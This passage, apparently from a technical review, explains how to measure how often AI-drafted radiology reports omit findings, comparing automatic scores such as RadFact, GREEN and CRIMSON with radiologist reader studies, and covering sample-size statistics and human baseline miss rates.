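| All labels except "No Finding" | 2,642 | about 0.46 | about 0.34 |

The last row follows from the published recall and case count for each label. The corrected drafts included 15 of the 101 pneumothoraces, down from 32 before correction. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that strict checking may remove some true findings, but overall recall does not show how many. An evaluator testing a drafting product with a built-in fact-checker should therefore measure recall on each urgent finding with the checker on and off.

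### Proofreading the text alone

Language models that proofread reports without the image have even less chance of finding an omission. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, *European Radiology*, 2026) tested the two models on 256 CT, MRI and X-ray reports with inserted errors. The errors were wrong locations, physically impossible findings, contradictory diagnoses and inappropriate recommendations, but not missing findings. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of them and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. Every report contained an error, so the results don't show how often the models would flag a correct report.

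Newer models are much better at this kind of proofreading. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, ran the model Qwen3 on 95,582 real reports and found a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. Its recall was 0.96 for "omission", one of their five types of error, but they define this as a mismatch between two parts of the same report, such as a nodule that appears in the findings but not in the impression. They explicitly excluded findings absent from the whole report, because only someone looking at the image could identify them. A product advertised as detecting 96% of omissions on this definition would still pass the central-line draft, since neither section mentions the pneumothorax.

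## Checking that a score detects omissions

RadFact's ranking of reports largely agrees with radiologists' when they count omissions and false findings together, but the agreement is little better than chance when they count omissions alone. Papers often publish only the combined result, so an evaluator should test a score on omissions separately before relying on it. The evaluator should check whether the score agrees with radiologists' omission counts, whether it falls after someone deletes a finding, what score an empty report gets, and whether the results hold on new data.

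### Agreement with radiologists on omissions

Most researchers validate their scores on ReXVal, which comes from the same 2023 study as RadCliQ. It has 50 chest X-ray studies, each with the original report and four candidate reports. Six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 candidates, using the six categories that GREEN later adopted. The candidates are real reports on other patients, not AI drafts. The study's researchers picked each one because it scored highly against the original report on one of four automatic scores.

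*RadRef* gives separate agreement rates for the two main kinds of error, again on pairs of candidates for the same X-ray. Guessing would give 50%, and the figures exclude ties.

| Score | Omissions | False findings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadRef | 70.2% | 69.8% | 73.1% |
| CRIMSON | 68.7% | 77.7% | 76.9% |
| GREEN | 68.5% | 71.4% | 73.9% |
| CheXbert F1 | 63.6% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| RadFact | 55.8% | 76.9% | 72.6% |
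| BERTScore | 55.3% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| ROUGE-L | 51.9% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 49.7% | 67.2% | 65.3% |
| BLEU-4 | 49.1% | 42.2% | 45.1% |

RadRef, CRIMSON and GREEN detected omissions significantly better than guessing, but 50 X-rays are too few to say which of the three is best. RadFact and the four scores below it were not significantly better than guessing.

RadFact's result is surprising because its logical recall measures coverage almost directly. The comparison seems to have used one RadFact value for both omitted and invented findings, which may partly explain the result. Suppose draft A omits one finding and invents three, while draft B omits two and invents none. A score that combines both kinds of error will reasonably rank B higher, but the omission test will count that ranking as wrong because B omits more findings. The evaluator should therefore run this test on the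 number they plan to report as coverage, such as RadFact's recall or GREEN's count of missing findings.

Bologna and colleagues ran a similar test on RadEval, a newer benchmark with 148 chest X-rays and three candidate reports for each. They compared language models' counts of omissions and false findings with radiologists' counts. Tau was between 0.52 and 0.59 for both types of error, so omissions were no harder to count than false findings on this benchmark.

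Comparing reports on different X-rays can make a score look better than it is. On ReXVal, longer reports tend to have more errors (a tau of 0.55 between length and error count). In RadRef, pooling reports on different X-rays raised BLEU-4's agreement with the radiologists from 45.1% to 70.7%, and every other reference-based score gained at least seven points. Baharoon and colleagues also compared reports on different X-rays to get their published correlations for CRIMSON on ReXVal, so report length may explain some of that agreement.

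Radiologists also disagree with one another about omissions. *ReEvalMed* found an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.45, depending on the set of candidates, between the numbers of significant omissions counted by pairs of the six ReXVal radiologists. It argues that a high correlation with these counts cannot by itself show that a score is reliable. But averaging six counts removes much of the noise. If any two radiologists correlate at 0.43, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.82 for the average of six readers and 0.60 for the average of two.

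The best evidence on real AI drafts comes from *RadRef*, which used only two radiologists. They compared 100 X-rays with AI drafts, half by MAIRA-2 and half by another model, LLaVA-Rad, and recorded findings that were visible on the X-ray but missing from the draft. *RadRef* then measured how often each score ranked two drafts in the same order as each radiologist did.

| Score | Agreement with reader 1 on omissions | Agreement with reader 2 on omissions |
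|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1 | 64.2% | 51.6% |
| RadRef | 64.1% | 53.0% |
| BLEU-4 | 63.4% | 53.5% |
| CRIMSON | 63.1% | 49.2% |
| GREEN | 61.0% | 53.4% |
| RadFact | 60.6% | 57.0% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 60.3% | 50.4% |
| The other reader | 65.6% | 62.7% |

No score was significantly better than chance at matching reader 2. Most scores matched reader 1 nearly as well as reader 2 did, but so did BLEU-4, which was no better than chance on ReXVal. The drafts described different X-rays, so these results may partly reflect report length or how abnormal each X-ray was.

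The test is also harder for reference-based scores because the readers judged each draft against the X-ray and could record findings missing from both the draft and the original report. They also counted a finding reported on the wrong side as an omission, but RadRef does not check which side a finding is on.

CRIMSON matched both readers on false findings about 76% of the time, so its weak result with reader 2 is specific to omissions. This evidence leaves it uncertain whether any of these scores can rank real AI drafts by how much they omit.

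### Deleting findings on purpose

In error injection, the evaluator plants the errors and so knows how many there are. Bologna and colleagues cite an early example, ReXErr, a 2024 method for writing clinically meaningful errors into radiology reports. For their own test, they had GPT-4.1 alter reports from RaTE-Eval, a benchmark covering nine types of imaging, by either adding one to three false findings or removing one to three real ones. GPT-4.1 then checked that each altered report was medically plausible, and an expert who read 100 of them found six implausible.

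With GPT-4.1 mini as the underlying model, GREEN's error counts had a tau of 0.91 with the number of false findings added and 0.75 with the number of findings removed. The researchers' own score, VERT, which asks a language model to count errors as GREEN does and also to give the report an overall mark, had taus of 0.89 and 0.75. Every approach found most of the false findings, so the undercounting of multiple omissions mentioned earlier did not extend to them.

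A model can reach a tau of 0.75 and still undercount omissions by a large margin. Suppose a third of the reports lack one finding, a third lack two and a third lack three, and a model counts one and two correctly but counts three as two. Its tau-b would still be 2/√6 ≈ 0.82. Undercounting also raises the GREEN score. If a draft matched five findings and missed three, all significant, GREEN should be 5/8 ≈ 0.63. A model that counted only two of the omissions would give 5/7 ≈ 0.71, and one that counted only one would give 5/6 ≈ 0.83. The evaluator should therefore compare the actual counts as well as the ranking.

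A simple version of this test doesn't need a language model. The evaluator takes reports from the hospital where the drafts will be used, deletes one finding from each, and checks whether the score falls. Many findings appear in both the findings section and the impression, so the evaluator should delete them from both. If the evaluator deletes an urgent finding from 100 reports and the score falls every time, they can be about 95% confident that it would fall for more than 97% of such deletions. The evaluator should then repeat the test with two, three and five deletions per report.

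Image-based scores also need this test, because deleting a true finding that the image model predicts with low confidence can slightly raise a draft's RadRef score.

A score should also fall further for a serious omission than for a trivial one. For *ReEvalMed*, researchers had a language model rewrite chest X-ray reports with one kind of change in each, and clinicians checked the results. In 40 of the pairs, the rewritten report lacks an important fact about a finding's location, severity, appearance or change over time. In another 40, it lacks an unimportant one. These are the average scores out of 100, calculated from the published figures for each kind of fact:

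| Score | Serious omission | Trivial omission |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 97 | 96 |
| CheXbert F1 | 95 | 96 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 83 | 72 |
| GREEN | 76 | 74 |
| BLEU | 75 | 53 |

Four of the five scores were higher for the reports with serious omissions than for those with trivial ones, and CheXbert F1 barely distinguished the two groups. This is partly because the researchers kept most of the surrounding text in the pairs with serious errors and often cut it from the others, so a trivial omission removed a larger share of the report. The cuts lower scores based on wording the most. But AI drafts also vary in length, and a score meant to reflect clinical risk should work despite that.

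Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, used the same 400 pairs to test whether each score could distinguish serious errors from harmless differences. For each score, they chose the cutoff that best balanced detecting the errors with accepting the differences. GREEN correctly classified 53.5% of the serious errors and 41.5% of the harmless differences, which is no better than guessing. CRIMSON correctly classified 75.0% and 80.5%, respectively.

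Language models given only a prompt describing the task were usually too strict. GPT-5.1 flagged 98.5% of the serious errors but accepted only 42.5% of the harmless differences. In a coverage test, a model like this would catch most omissions but also penalize drafts for unusual wording, so measured coverage would be too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best balance, flagging 91.5% of the serious errors and accepting 84.0% of the harmless differences. Asking it to list the differences first and then judge their severity made the balance worse.

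These percentages do not show how well a score detects omissions, because only 40 of the 200 pairs with serious errors involve one. A score that missed every omission could still detect 80% of the serious errors. An evaluator who uses this benchmark should report results for those 40 pairs separately.

Radiologists may also disagree that a planted error is serious. Corbière and colleagues built a benchmark called MetricEval-BodyCT from 100 CT studies, with three altered reports for each. A language model inserted up to seven errors per report, all intended to be clinically significant. Two radiologists from a group of four then read each report without knowing what the model had changed. They recorded 1,582 errors and rated only 29% of them significant. Anyone who plants errors to test a weighted score should therefore have radiologists rate the importance of those errors first.

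Changing a word can remove a finding as effectively as deleting a sentence. Mall's *Fluent but wrong* describes a 25-word report on the lower spine that differed from the original in one word, with "sclerotic" in place of "lytic". A lytic lesion is an area where disease has destroyed bone, and a sclerotic one is an area of abnormally dense bone. The altered report omits the real finding and adds a false one, yet it scored a perfect 1.00 for both recall and precision on RadFact.

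This is a single example, and Mall heads AI engineering at Harrison.ai, which promotes its own scoring method. Also, RadFact's published prompts are written for chest X-rays. But an evaluator can easily check for the failure by swapping "lytic" for "sclerotic", "left" for "right" or "enlarged" for "normal" in a few dozen reports and seeing whether recall falls.

Harrison.ai's own score marked a correct answer wrong because it did not use the word "migrated". The expected answer was that a stent in the esophagus had migrated, and the company's newer model answered that the stent had slipped out of position and was lying in the stomach. A test of a score should therefore include changes of wording that keep the meaning, which should leave the score about the same.

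### The empty-report test

An empty report omits everything, so a measure of coverage should never rate it above a draft that contains a true finding. *RadRef* compared an empty report with MAIRA-2's draft for each of 150 X-rays. The empty report earned one point when it outscored the draft and half a point for a tie, and the paper gives the total as a percentage of the 150 X-rays.

| Score | Empty report's result against MAIRA-2 |
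|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 1.0% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 6.7% |
| GREEN | 10.7% |
| CheXbert F1 | 21.0% |
| RadRef | 30.7% |
| CRIMSON | 54.7% |
| BERTScore | 90.7% |

A coverage score should be low for an empty report, but a low result is weak evidence that the score detects omissions. BLEU-4 scores an empty report near zero because the report shares no four-word sequences with the radiologist's. On ReXVal, however, BLEU-4 ranked reports by their omissions no better than guessing.

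BERTScore's result is much worse. Examples from Mall and colleagues suggest that this is because BERTScore gives almost any text a high score. The non-answer "Cannot be determined from this image" scored 0.819. On one chest X-ray, an acceptable report scored 0.855, and a report that ruled out an effusion visible in the image scored 0.843.

CRIMSON's 54.7% looks nearly as bad mainly because Baharoon and colleagues deliberately chose a normal template as the score's zero point. An empty report also has no abnormal findings, so it scores the same as the template. If the radiologist's report is normal, an empty report and a correct normal draft both score 1, so the draft can at best tie. If 60 of the 150 X-rays were normal, ties on those alone would give the empty report 20%. It would gain more wherever MAIRA-2 added a false finding.

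CRIMSON's zero point is poorly suited to measuring coverage. Suppose a patient's only abnormality is a pneumothorax. A draft that reports it and adds three false findings that would each call for non-urgent action has a coverage of 1 but a CRIMSON score of −0.33, while an empty report scores 0. To measure coverage with CRIMSON, an evaluator can divide the credit for correct findings by the total weight of the radiologist's findings and leave out the penalty for false ones. The draft would then score 1 and the empty report 0.

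The evaluator should repeat the test with a template that lists normal findings. In the earlier central-line case, the stock text covers two of the radiologist's six statements but none of the abnormal ones, so only recall on abnormal statements correctly gives it a score of 0.

### Transfer to other data

A score that does well on ReXVal may not do well elsewhere. CRIMSON's lead over GREEN is narrow even on ReXVal. Baharoon and colleagues found that CRIMSON had the higher Pearson correlation in all four sets of candidates but the higher tau in only two. Bologna and colleagues compared the scores on two other benchmarks, where GREEN did better than CRIMSON. The figures below are the absolute values of tau when every method used GPT-4.1 mini.

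| Score | RadEval (error counts) | RaTE-Eval (overall marks) |
|---|---|---|
| VERT | 0.371 | 0.447 |
| GREEN | 0.332 | 0.420 |
| RadFact | 0.295 | 0.312 |
| CRIMSON | 0.264 | 0.218 |
| FineRadScore | 0.173 | 0.137 |
| GREEN's error count | 0.561 | 0.197 |

The setup may have put CRIMSON at a disadvantage, because its developers designed it around GPT-5.2. But CRIMSON also scored below GREEN on both benchmarks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with Claude Sonnet 4.6. RaTE-Eval covers 22 parts of the body, and CRIMSON's rules are for chest X-rays, so a poor result there is unsurprising. That doesn't explain the result on RadEval, which contains only chest X-rays. The researchers were also comparing these scores with their own, VERT.

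Lu and colleagues found the opposite, with CRIMSON far ahead of GREEN. They tested whether a score separates serious errors from harmless differences, which CRIMSON's weights are designed to do. RadEval instead uses the number of errors as its target, so a report with one dangerous omission counts as better than a report with two lesser ones. Neither ranking shows which score is better at detecting omissions.

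The last row of the table shows how much agreement depends on the way radiologists rated the reports. GREEN's plain error count agreed best with the radiologists on RadEval, where they had counted errors, but poorly on RaTE-Eval, where they had scored each report from 0 to 5. Three errors may ruin a short report but hardly affect a long one. An evaluator who wants to know how many findings a draft leaves out should validate the score against counts of omissions, which RaTE-Eval does not have.

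Training a score on one benchmark can make it less reliable on others. Bologna and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-30B, on about 1,500 examples from RaTE-Eval. The fine-tuned model's tau on that benchmark's test set was 0.578, higher than that of any other method they tried, but on RadEval it was 0.185, lower than GREEN's.

Changing the underlying model's settings can matter as much. With Claude Opus, GREEN's tau on RaTE-Eval was 0.449 at a low reasoning setting and 0.200 at a high one. The evaluator should therefore record the exact model, prompt and settings, and repeat all four checks whenever any of them changes.

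For CT, the evidence is thinner and concerns omissions only indirectly. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight scores on chest CT reports. Clinical experts rated the 175 AI-written reports on which the scores disagreed most. GREEN agreed best with the experts, with a Spearman correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.70, followed by RadGraph-F1 at 0.53. The scores based on word overlap were between 0.26 and 0.35. CRG, a score designed for CT that compares lists of labels, had a negative correlation. These figures may not hold for ordinary reports, on which the scores disagree less.

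They also used a language model to plant errors in the radiologists' own reports. GREEN fell by 0.08 on average after one error, 0.13 after two and 0.61 after several, while BERTScore fell by only about 0.02 even after several. The language model mostly swapped left and right or reversed a negation, so the test shows how the scores respond to contradictions, not to missing findings. Nobody independently checked the edits.

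MetricEval-BodyCT is better suited to testing omissions on CT, because radiologists recorded the category and significance of every error. Corbière and colleagues report that RadMatch, run with an open model, agreed with the radiologists on significant errors as well as the radiologists agreed with one another. That result covers all kinds of error, not only omissions, and the same team built both the score and the benchmark. Most of the recorded errors were false findings or differences in certainty, so fewer omissions are available for a separate test than the total of 1,582 suggests. An evaluator may need to add more reports with findings deleted, especially urgent findings.

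## Counting omissions with radiologist readers

Automatic scores do not yet reliably show how much real drafts omit, so an evaluator who needs an omission rate has to ask radiologists to compare drafts with the images and count the omissions. The rate depends heavily on the radiologists' instructions and on how many patients in the test set have dangerous findings.

### Setting up the study

The reader study in *RadRef* had a sound basic design. For each of the 100 X-rays, the two radiologists saw the AI draft and the original radiologist's report in random order and without labels. They graded both against the image using the same written rules.

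The image lets readers notice findings that both reports leave out. Removing the labels matters because a reader who knows that software wrote a report may search harder for its mistakes or trust it too much. Grading the original reports by the same rules provides a baseline. Twelve omissions in 100 drafts would be alarming if the radiologists' reports on the same patients had two, but much less so if they had 15.

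Removing the source labels from reports does not always hide who or what wrote them. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, had three radiologists grade reports on 478 emergency patients at a Seoul hospital. The median length was 5 words for radiologists' reports and 275 words for those by Google's MedGemma. A reader could probably tell the two apart after a few cases. Evaluators can check for this by asking readers to guess the source of each report and publishing how often they were right.

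Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* and classed 68 as retrospective or technical validation. They had high concerns about blinding in 61 of those 68, and high or serious concerns about the handling of failed drafts in all 68. If researchers drop blank or cut-off drafts, the omission rate leaves out the worst cases, so a failed draft should count as omitting every required finding.

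Lim and colleagues' readers saw six reports on each patient in a single session, five by AI models and one by a radiologist. If one report mentions a nodule, the reader will check whether the other five do. This makes omissions easier to catch, except when all six reports leave out the same nodule. Readers should therefore write down what they see before they open any report.

### Written rules for an omission

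The readers in the *RadRef* study followed these rules:

| What the report does | How the readers recorded it |
|---|---|
| Leaves out a finding that is visible on the X-ray | Omission |
| Gives the wrong side, severity or position | Omission, with the error noted |
| Calls an abnormal structure normal | False finding |
| Makes another claim that the X-ray does not support | False finding |
| Compares the X-ray with earlier ones, or adds boilerplate | Ignored |

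Under the third rule, a draft that states "no pneumothorax" when the X-ray shows one has a false finding, so the missed pneumothorax may not appear in the omission count. An evaluator should record these false denials in a separate column and add them to the findings the draft never mentions when calculating a miss rate. Under the last rule, a draft is not penalized for failing to mention that an effusion has grown.

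The rules also don't weight findings by importance, so a missing aortic calcification counts as much as a missing pneumothorax. CLARITY, the rubric in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, handles this better because its readers also mark whether each category of finding is relevant to the patient. A report is admissible if it is correct on every relevant category. In the central-line case, the draft would fail because of the pneumothorax, and a missing calcification would probably not affect the result.

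Readers do not always apply written rules as intended. *RadRef* had to audit its counts afterward to reconcile the radiologists' marks with the instructions, and published some results from the original counts and others from the audited ones. An evaluator could avoid much of this by having the readers mark 20 or 30 trial reports and compare their marks, then rewriting any ambiguous rule.

### Settling what the image shows

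When two readers disagree about a finding, a third can decide, or the two can discuss it and reach a consensus. The evaluator should keep the readers' original marks, which are needed to measure their agreement.

The original marks also help to estimate how many omissions both readers overlooked. Suppose reader A marks 30 omissions, reader B marks 28, and 21 are on both lists, so together they found 37. Reader A caught 21 of B's 28, or 75%. If A catches 75% of all omissions, the total is about 30/0.75 = 40, so both readers missed three. The real total is probably higher, because a finding that one radiologist overlooks is usually hard for another to see too.

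A CT scan taken soon after the X-ray is stronger evidence. Lim and colleagues chose patients who had both on the same day, and a radiologist reviewed each CT for 15 kinds of abnormality after the readers had finished grading.

However, a CT shows things that no one could see on the X-ray. One patient, a 66-year-old woman with a fever, had an X-ray that looked normal to every reader, but her CT showed faint opacities in both lungs that suggested pneumonia. A report that called her chest normal omitted nothing visible on the X-ray but missed a pneumonia when judged against the CT. Comparing the draft with the X-ray measures how well it reads the image, while comparing it with the CT measures how much disease goes unreported. An evaluator can get both measures by having a radiologist look at each X-ray again with the CT alongside and mark which CT findings are visible in hindsight. Recall on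 the visible findings is the fairer measure of the draft.

Using CT as the standard also limits the study to patients whose doctors ordered a CT scan, and these patients are likely to be sicker than average. When the drafts describe CT scans, there is usually no better image to check against, so the evaluator has to rely on a panel of senior radiologists, later scans, or the results of surgery and biopsies.

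### How many positive cases a test needs

Suppose a system misses a share p of pneumothoraces. The chance that it misses none of n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the evaluator sees no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 100 pneumothoraces and no misses, the evaluator can rule out a miss rate above about 3%. Showing that the rate is under 1% takes 300 pneumothoraces with no misses. If 1% of scans show a pneumothorax, the evaluator would need about 30,000 consecutive scans to find 300. At three minutes per scan, two readers would spend a combined 3,000 hours on them.

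A single miss raises the requirement considerably:

| Misses observed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Positive cases needed to show a rate under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775 |

The evaluator has to choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases after each miss until the bound drops below 1% would make the 95% figure wrong.

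Good systems will often fail a test with 300 cases. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of missing none of 300 pneumothoraces. With about 2,000 pneumothoraces in the test, it would have roughly an 80% chance of passing.

Published miss rates are well above 1%, so most current tests can aim to estimate the miss rate instead of setting an upper bound on it. Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, tested a drafting model on 2,145 chest X-rays. Its reports included 181 of 190 pneumothoraces that radiologists had marked on the images, a miss rate of 4.7% (95% interval roughly 2.5% to 9%). If an evaluator expects a miss rate near 20%, about 250 positive cases will give an estimate accurate to within five percentage points.

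Only independent patients count toward n. Having four radiologists grade the same draft doesn't increase it, and neither does generating ten drafts of the same X-ray. The calculation also applies to each finding separately. If a test set has 30 cases each of ten urgent findings and the system misses none of the 300, its overall miss rate for that mix is probably under 1%, but for any one of the ten findings the evaluator can only rule out rates above about 10%.

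### What enriched test sets distort

Because consecutive scans contain so few emergencies, evaluators usually enrich the test set, which means adding extra patients who have the rare findings. Here is an invented system that reports 90% of real pneumothoraces and invents one in 2% of the patients who have none:

| | 30,000 consecutive scans | Enriched set of 600 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothoraces | 300 | 300 |
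| Pneumothoraces reported | 270 | 270 |
| Pneumothoraces invented | 594 | 6 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Pneumothoraces missed per 1,000 scans | 1 | 50 |

Enrichment leaves recall unchanged here, but it makes precision look far better than it would be in practice and misses look 50 times as frequent. Omissions per report and the share of reports with an omission therefore don't reflect ordinary practice unless the evaluator reweights them. To reweight omissions per report, the evaluator multiplies the miss rate for each finding by how often the finding occurs in ordinary practice, then adds up the results. If pneumothorax occurs in 1% of scans and the system misses 10% of cases, it contributes one omission per 1,000 scans. If effusion occurs in 20% of scans and the system misses 15% of cases, it contributes 30.

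Recall changes if the added patients are unlike the usual ones. Searching old reports for the word "pneumothorax" is the easiest way to find cases, but it finds only those that a radiologist noticed. The radiologists' own miss rate would then be zero, and the subtle cases would be absent. Searching for pneumothoraces on later CTs, or for patients who received a chest drain, avoids most of this problem.

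In Lim and colleagues' study, readers found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 17.7% of their ratings of radiologists' reports on patients aged 65 or over, compared with 9.3% for younger patients. Adding older patients to a test set would therefore raise the radiologists' baseline miss rate even if they worked just as carefully. Readers may also look harder once they realize that half of the scans show an emergency. Mixing the added cases into a larger set of consecutive scans makes this less likely.

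### Results on chest X-rays

Early reader studies mostly asked which report radiologists preferred. According to Tran and colleagues, radiologists preferred 40.5% of the reports by Google's Med-PaLM M to the originals. According to Huang and colleagues' review, at least half of the raters judged reports by a later Google model, Flamingo-CXR, equal to or better than the clinician's in 77.7% of cases from one dataset and 56.1% from another. Both the AI reports and the clinicians' reports contained clinically significant errors.

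Radiologists' preference for a report is a poor guide to whether it omits findings. In Hong and colleagues' study, four radiologists graded every report, which gave 8,580 ratings for each source. They ranked the AI report above both the radiologist's and GPT-4's in 60.0% of ratings. But they would have signed the AI report without changes in 70.5% of ratings, slightly less often than the radiologist's (73.3%). According to Huang and colleagues' review, they noted a missed finding in 18.5% of ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. That 0.7-point gap could be due to chance even if all 8,580 ratings per source were independent, and they were not, because four radiologists rated each source's report on the same X-ray.

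Some newer studies assess whether a report is acceptable, but they don't count omissions either. In a study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, seven thoracic radiologists judged AI reports without a reference report and found them about as acceptable as radiologists' reports.

Lim and colleagues have the most informative recent comparison because they graded the same reports in two ways. Three readers used RADPEER, a peer-review scale from the American College of Radiology whose worst grade, 3b, means an unacceptable miss that is likely to be clinically significant. The researchers also used software to extract the findings from each report and compared them with the CT. The 2025 preprint gives the detailed counts.

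| Source of the report | Median words | Ratings of 3b | Effusions reported (of 202) | Nodules or masses reported (of 112) | Pneumothoraces reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3% | 138 | 41 | 7 |
| Radiologists | 5 | 13.9% | 87 | 23 | 7 |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8% | 145 | 30 | 2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5% | 88 | 8 | 5 |
| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9% | 97 | 4 | 4 |
| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0% | 43 | 1 | 0 |

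The radiologists' reports left out 115 of the 202 effusions. Some were probably too small to see on an X-ray, and others may have seemed too minor for a five-word report. But AIRead reported 51 more effusions than the radiologists and wrongly reported one in only 22 of the 276 patients without any, so many of the unreported effusions must have been visible.

MedGemma reported the most effusions, but it also reported a lung opacity in 116 of the 221 patients who had none, so coverage can mislead when false findings are not limited. The test included only nine pneumothoraces, so it gives little information about how well systems report that emergency. For a system that reported seven of them, the 95% interval runs from 40% to 97%.

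AIRead's lead warrants caution. Two of the paper's five authors are shareholders in its maker, Soombit.ai, and hold senior posts there, although they had no role in managing or analyzing the data. The company trained AIRead partly on reports from Korean hospitals, and the readers worked at one, so AIRead's brief style may have suited them. The researchers also gave every model a single frontal X-ray and no clinical information. MAIRA-2 can use a side view, an earlier scan and the indication, so it probably performed below its best.

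RADPEER doesn't separate omissions from other serious disagreements, so the 3b rates are not omission rates. The CT comparison comes closer to measuring omissions, but it depends on software reading the reports correctly.

### Automatic scores against CLARITY verdicts

In the CLARITY study, two radiologists graded ten MedGemma-27B drafts for each of 97 chest X-rays. Only 39.4% of the 970 drafts were admissible, compared with 69% of the original reports. The researchers then tested how well 14 versions of automatic scores tracked these verdicts by averaging the scores and verdicts over each X-ray's ten drafts and calculating the Spearman correlation.

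| Score | Correlation with radiologists' verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| RadCliQ-v1 (sign reversed) | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.62 |
| RaTEScore | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.13 | −0.34 to 0.09 |

The other seven versions had correlations between 0.14 and 0.48. GREEN probably did best because it discounts insignificant errors, much as CLARITY ignores irrelevant findings. The researchers did not test RadFact or CRIMSON.

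Even GREEN's result is weaker evidence than it appears. The test averages over ten drafts, so it measures whether a score can identify the X-rays MedGemma handled badly, not whether it can identify which of the ten drafts a hospital should trust. X-rays with many abnormalities will tend to produce both low scores and inadmissible drafts, whether or not the score can tell a complete draft from an incomplete one. BERTScore has a correlation of 0.47 even though it usually rates an empty report above a real draft, so a metric can show this kind of agreement without detecting omissions.

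The verdicts also combine missing and incorrect findings. Readers recorded the two separately, so the labels could be used to calculate an omission rate for each category, but the paper reports only admissibility. The 97 X-rays were the ones the radiologists finished in the time available, not a random sample, and the paper does not report how often the two readers agreed.

### Results on CT

Reader evidence on CT is more limited. In Wang and colleagues' study of Astra, six radiologists with up to ten years' experience wrote reports with and without its drafts. With the drafts, the average completeness grade for abdominal scans rose by 11.0% for the three junior radiologists and 11.6% for the three more experienced ones. These averages don't show how many findings the reports omitted or how many of those were urgent.

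In one published chest case, Astra missed a small pouch in the windpipe and the radiologist working alone missed a tiny lung nodule, but the report they produced together covered nearly everything. Wang and colleagues also compared Astra's chest reports with an image classifier on 18 diseases. Astra had higher precision and lower recall, which suggests a strict certainty threshold for reporting a disease.

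### Human omission rates as a baseline

A draft that omits findings as often as radiologists do may still be unsafe, but an evaluator cannot interpret an AI omission rate without knowing the human one. The chest X-ray studies give very different figures:

| Study | What the readers counted | Radiologists' reports | AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Ratings that noted a missed finding | 17.8% | 18.5% |
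| Lim and colleagues | Ratings of 3b | 13.9% | 5.3% to 43.0% |
| CLARITY | Reports with a relevant finding wrong or missing | 30.9% | 60.6% |

In the Mayo Clinic study mentioned earlier, by contrast, only 8.0% of radiologists' reports had an omission. Differing definitions explain part of the spread, and working conditions may explain some too. For about a year of Lim and colleagues' study period, a strike by trainee doctors left board-certified radiologists to cover the emergency department on top of their usual work. Their reports had a 3b rate of 15.8%, compared with 13.3% for residents' reports before the strike. The difference may well be chance, but the more qualified radiologists did not set a higher standard for the AI to meet.

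An evaluator should therefore compare the AI-generated reports with the original reports on the same patients, graded by the same readers, rather than with a baseline from another study.

### Reader agreement and pass marks

Radiologists often disagree about what a report has missed. A common measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in readers' counts that reflects real differences between reports rather than differences between readers or noise. In the *RadRef* study, the ICC for omissions and false findings combined was 0.21 for one reader and 0.35 for the average of two. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of about 15 readers would reach 0.80.

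An ICC can also be low because the reports are all similar in quality, but the same two readers agreed only moderately on the simpler task of ranking the AI and human reports on each X-ray by number of omissions (tau = 0.39).

Readers seem to disagree more about misses than about errors that are visible in the text. Lim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for hallucinations, which they defined as information that a single frontal X-ray could not provide, such as a reference to a side view. It was 0.39 for 3b ratings and 0.21 for 3b ratings of the radiologists' own reports.

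This matters for any pass mark. Suppose a hospital will accept a system only if no more than 10% of its reports contain an unacceptable, clinically significant miss. The hospital must also decide whose opinion counts. Lim and colleagues give the total number of 3b ratings and the share of reports on which all three readers agreed, which is enough to work out the range for each rule:

| A report fails if | Radiologists' reports that fail | AIRead reports that fail |
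|---|---|---|
| Any of the three readers gives it 3b | 28% to 33% | 14% to 15% |
| All three readers give it 3b | At most 4.4% | At most 0.6% |
| Average over the three readers | 13.9% | 5.3% |

Whether the reports pass depends on how the three readers' judgments are combined. AIRead passes on the average but fails if one reader's objection is enough. The radiologists' reports pass only if all three readers must object, and they fail on the average. At most three of AIRead's 478 reports got a 3b from all three readers, but at least 67 got a 3b from one or more readers.

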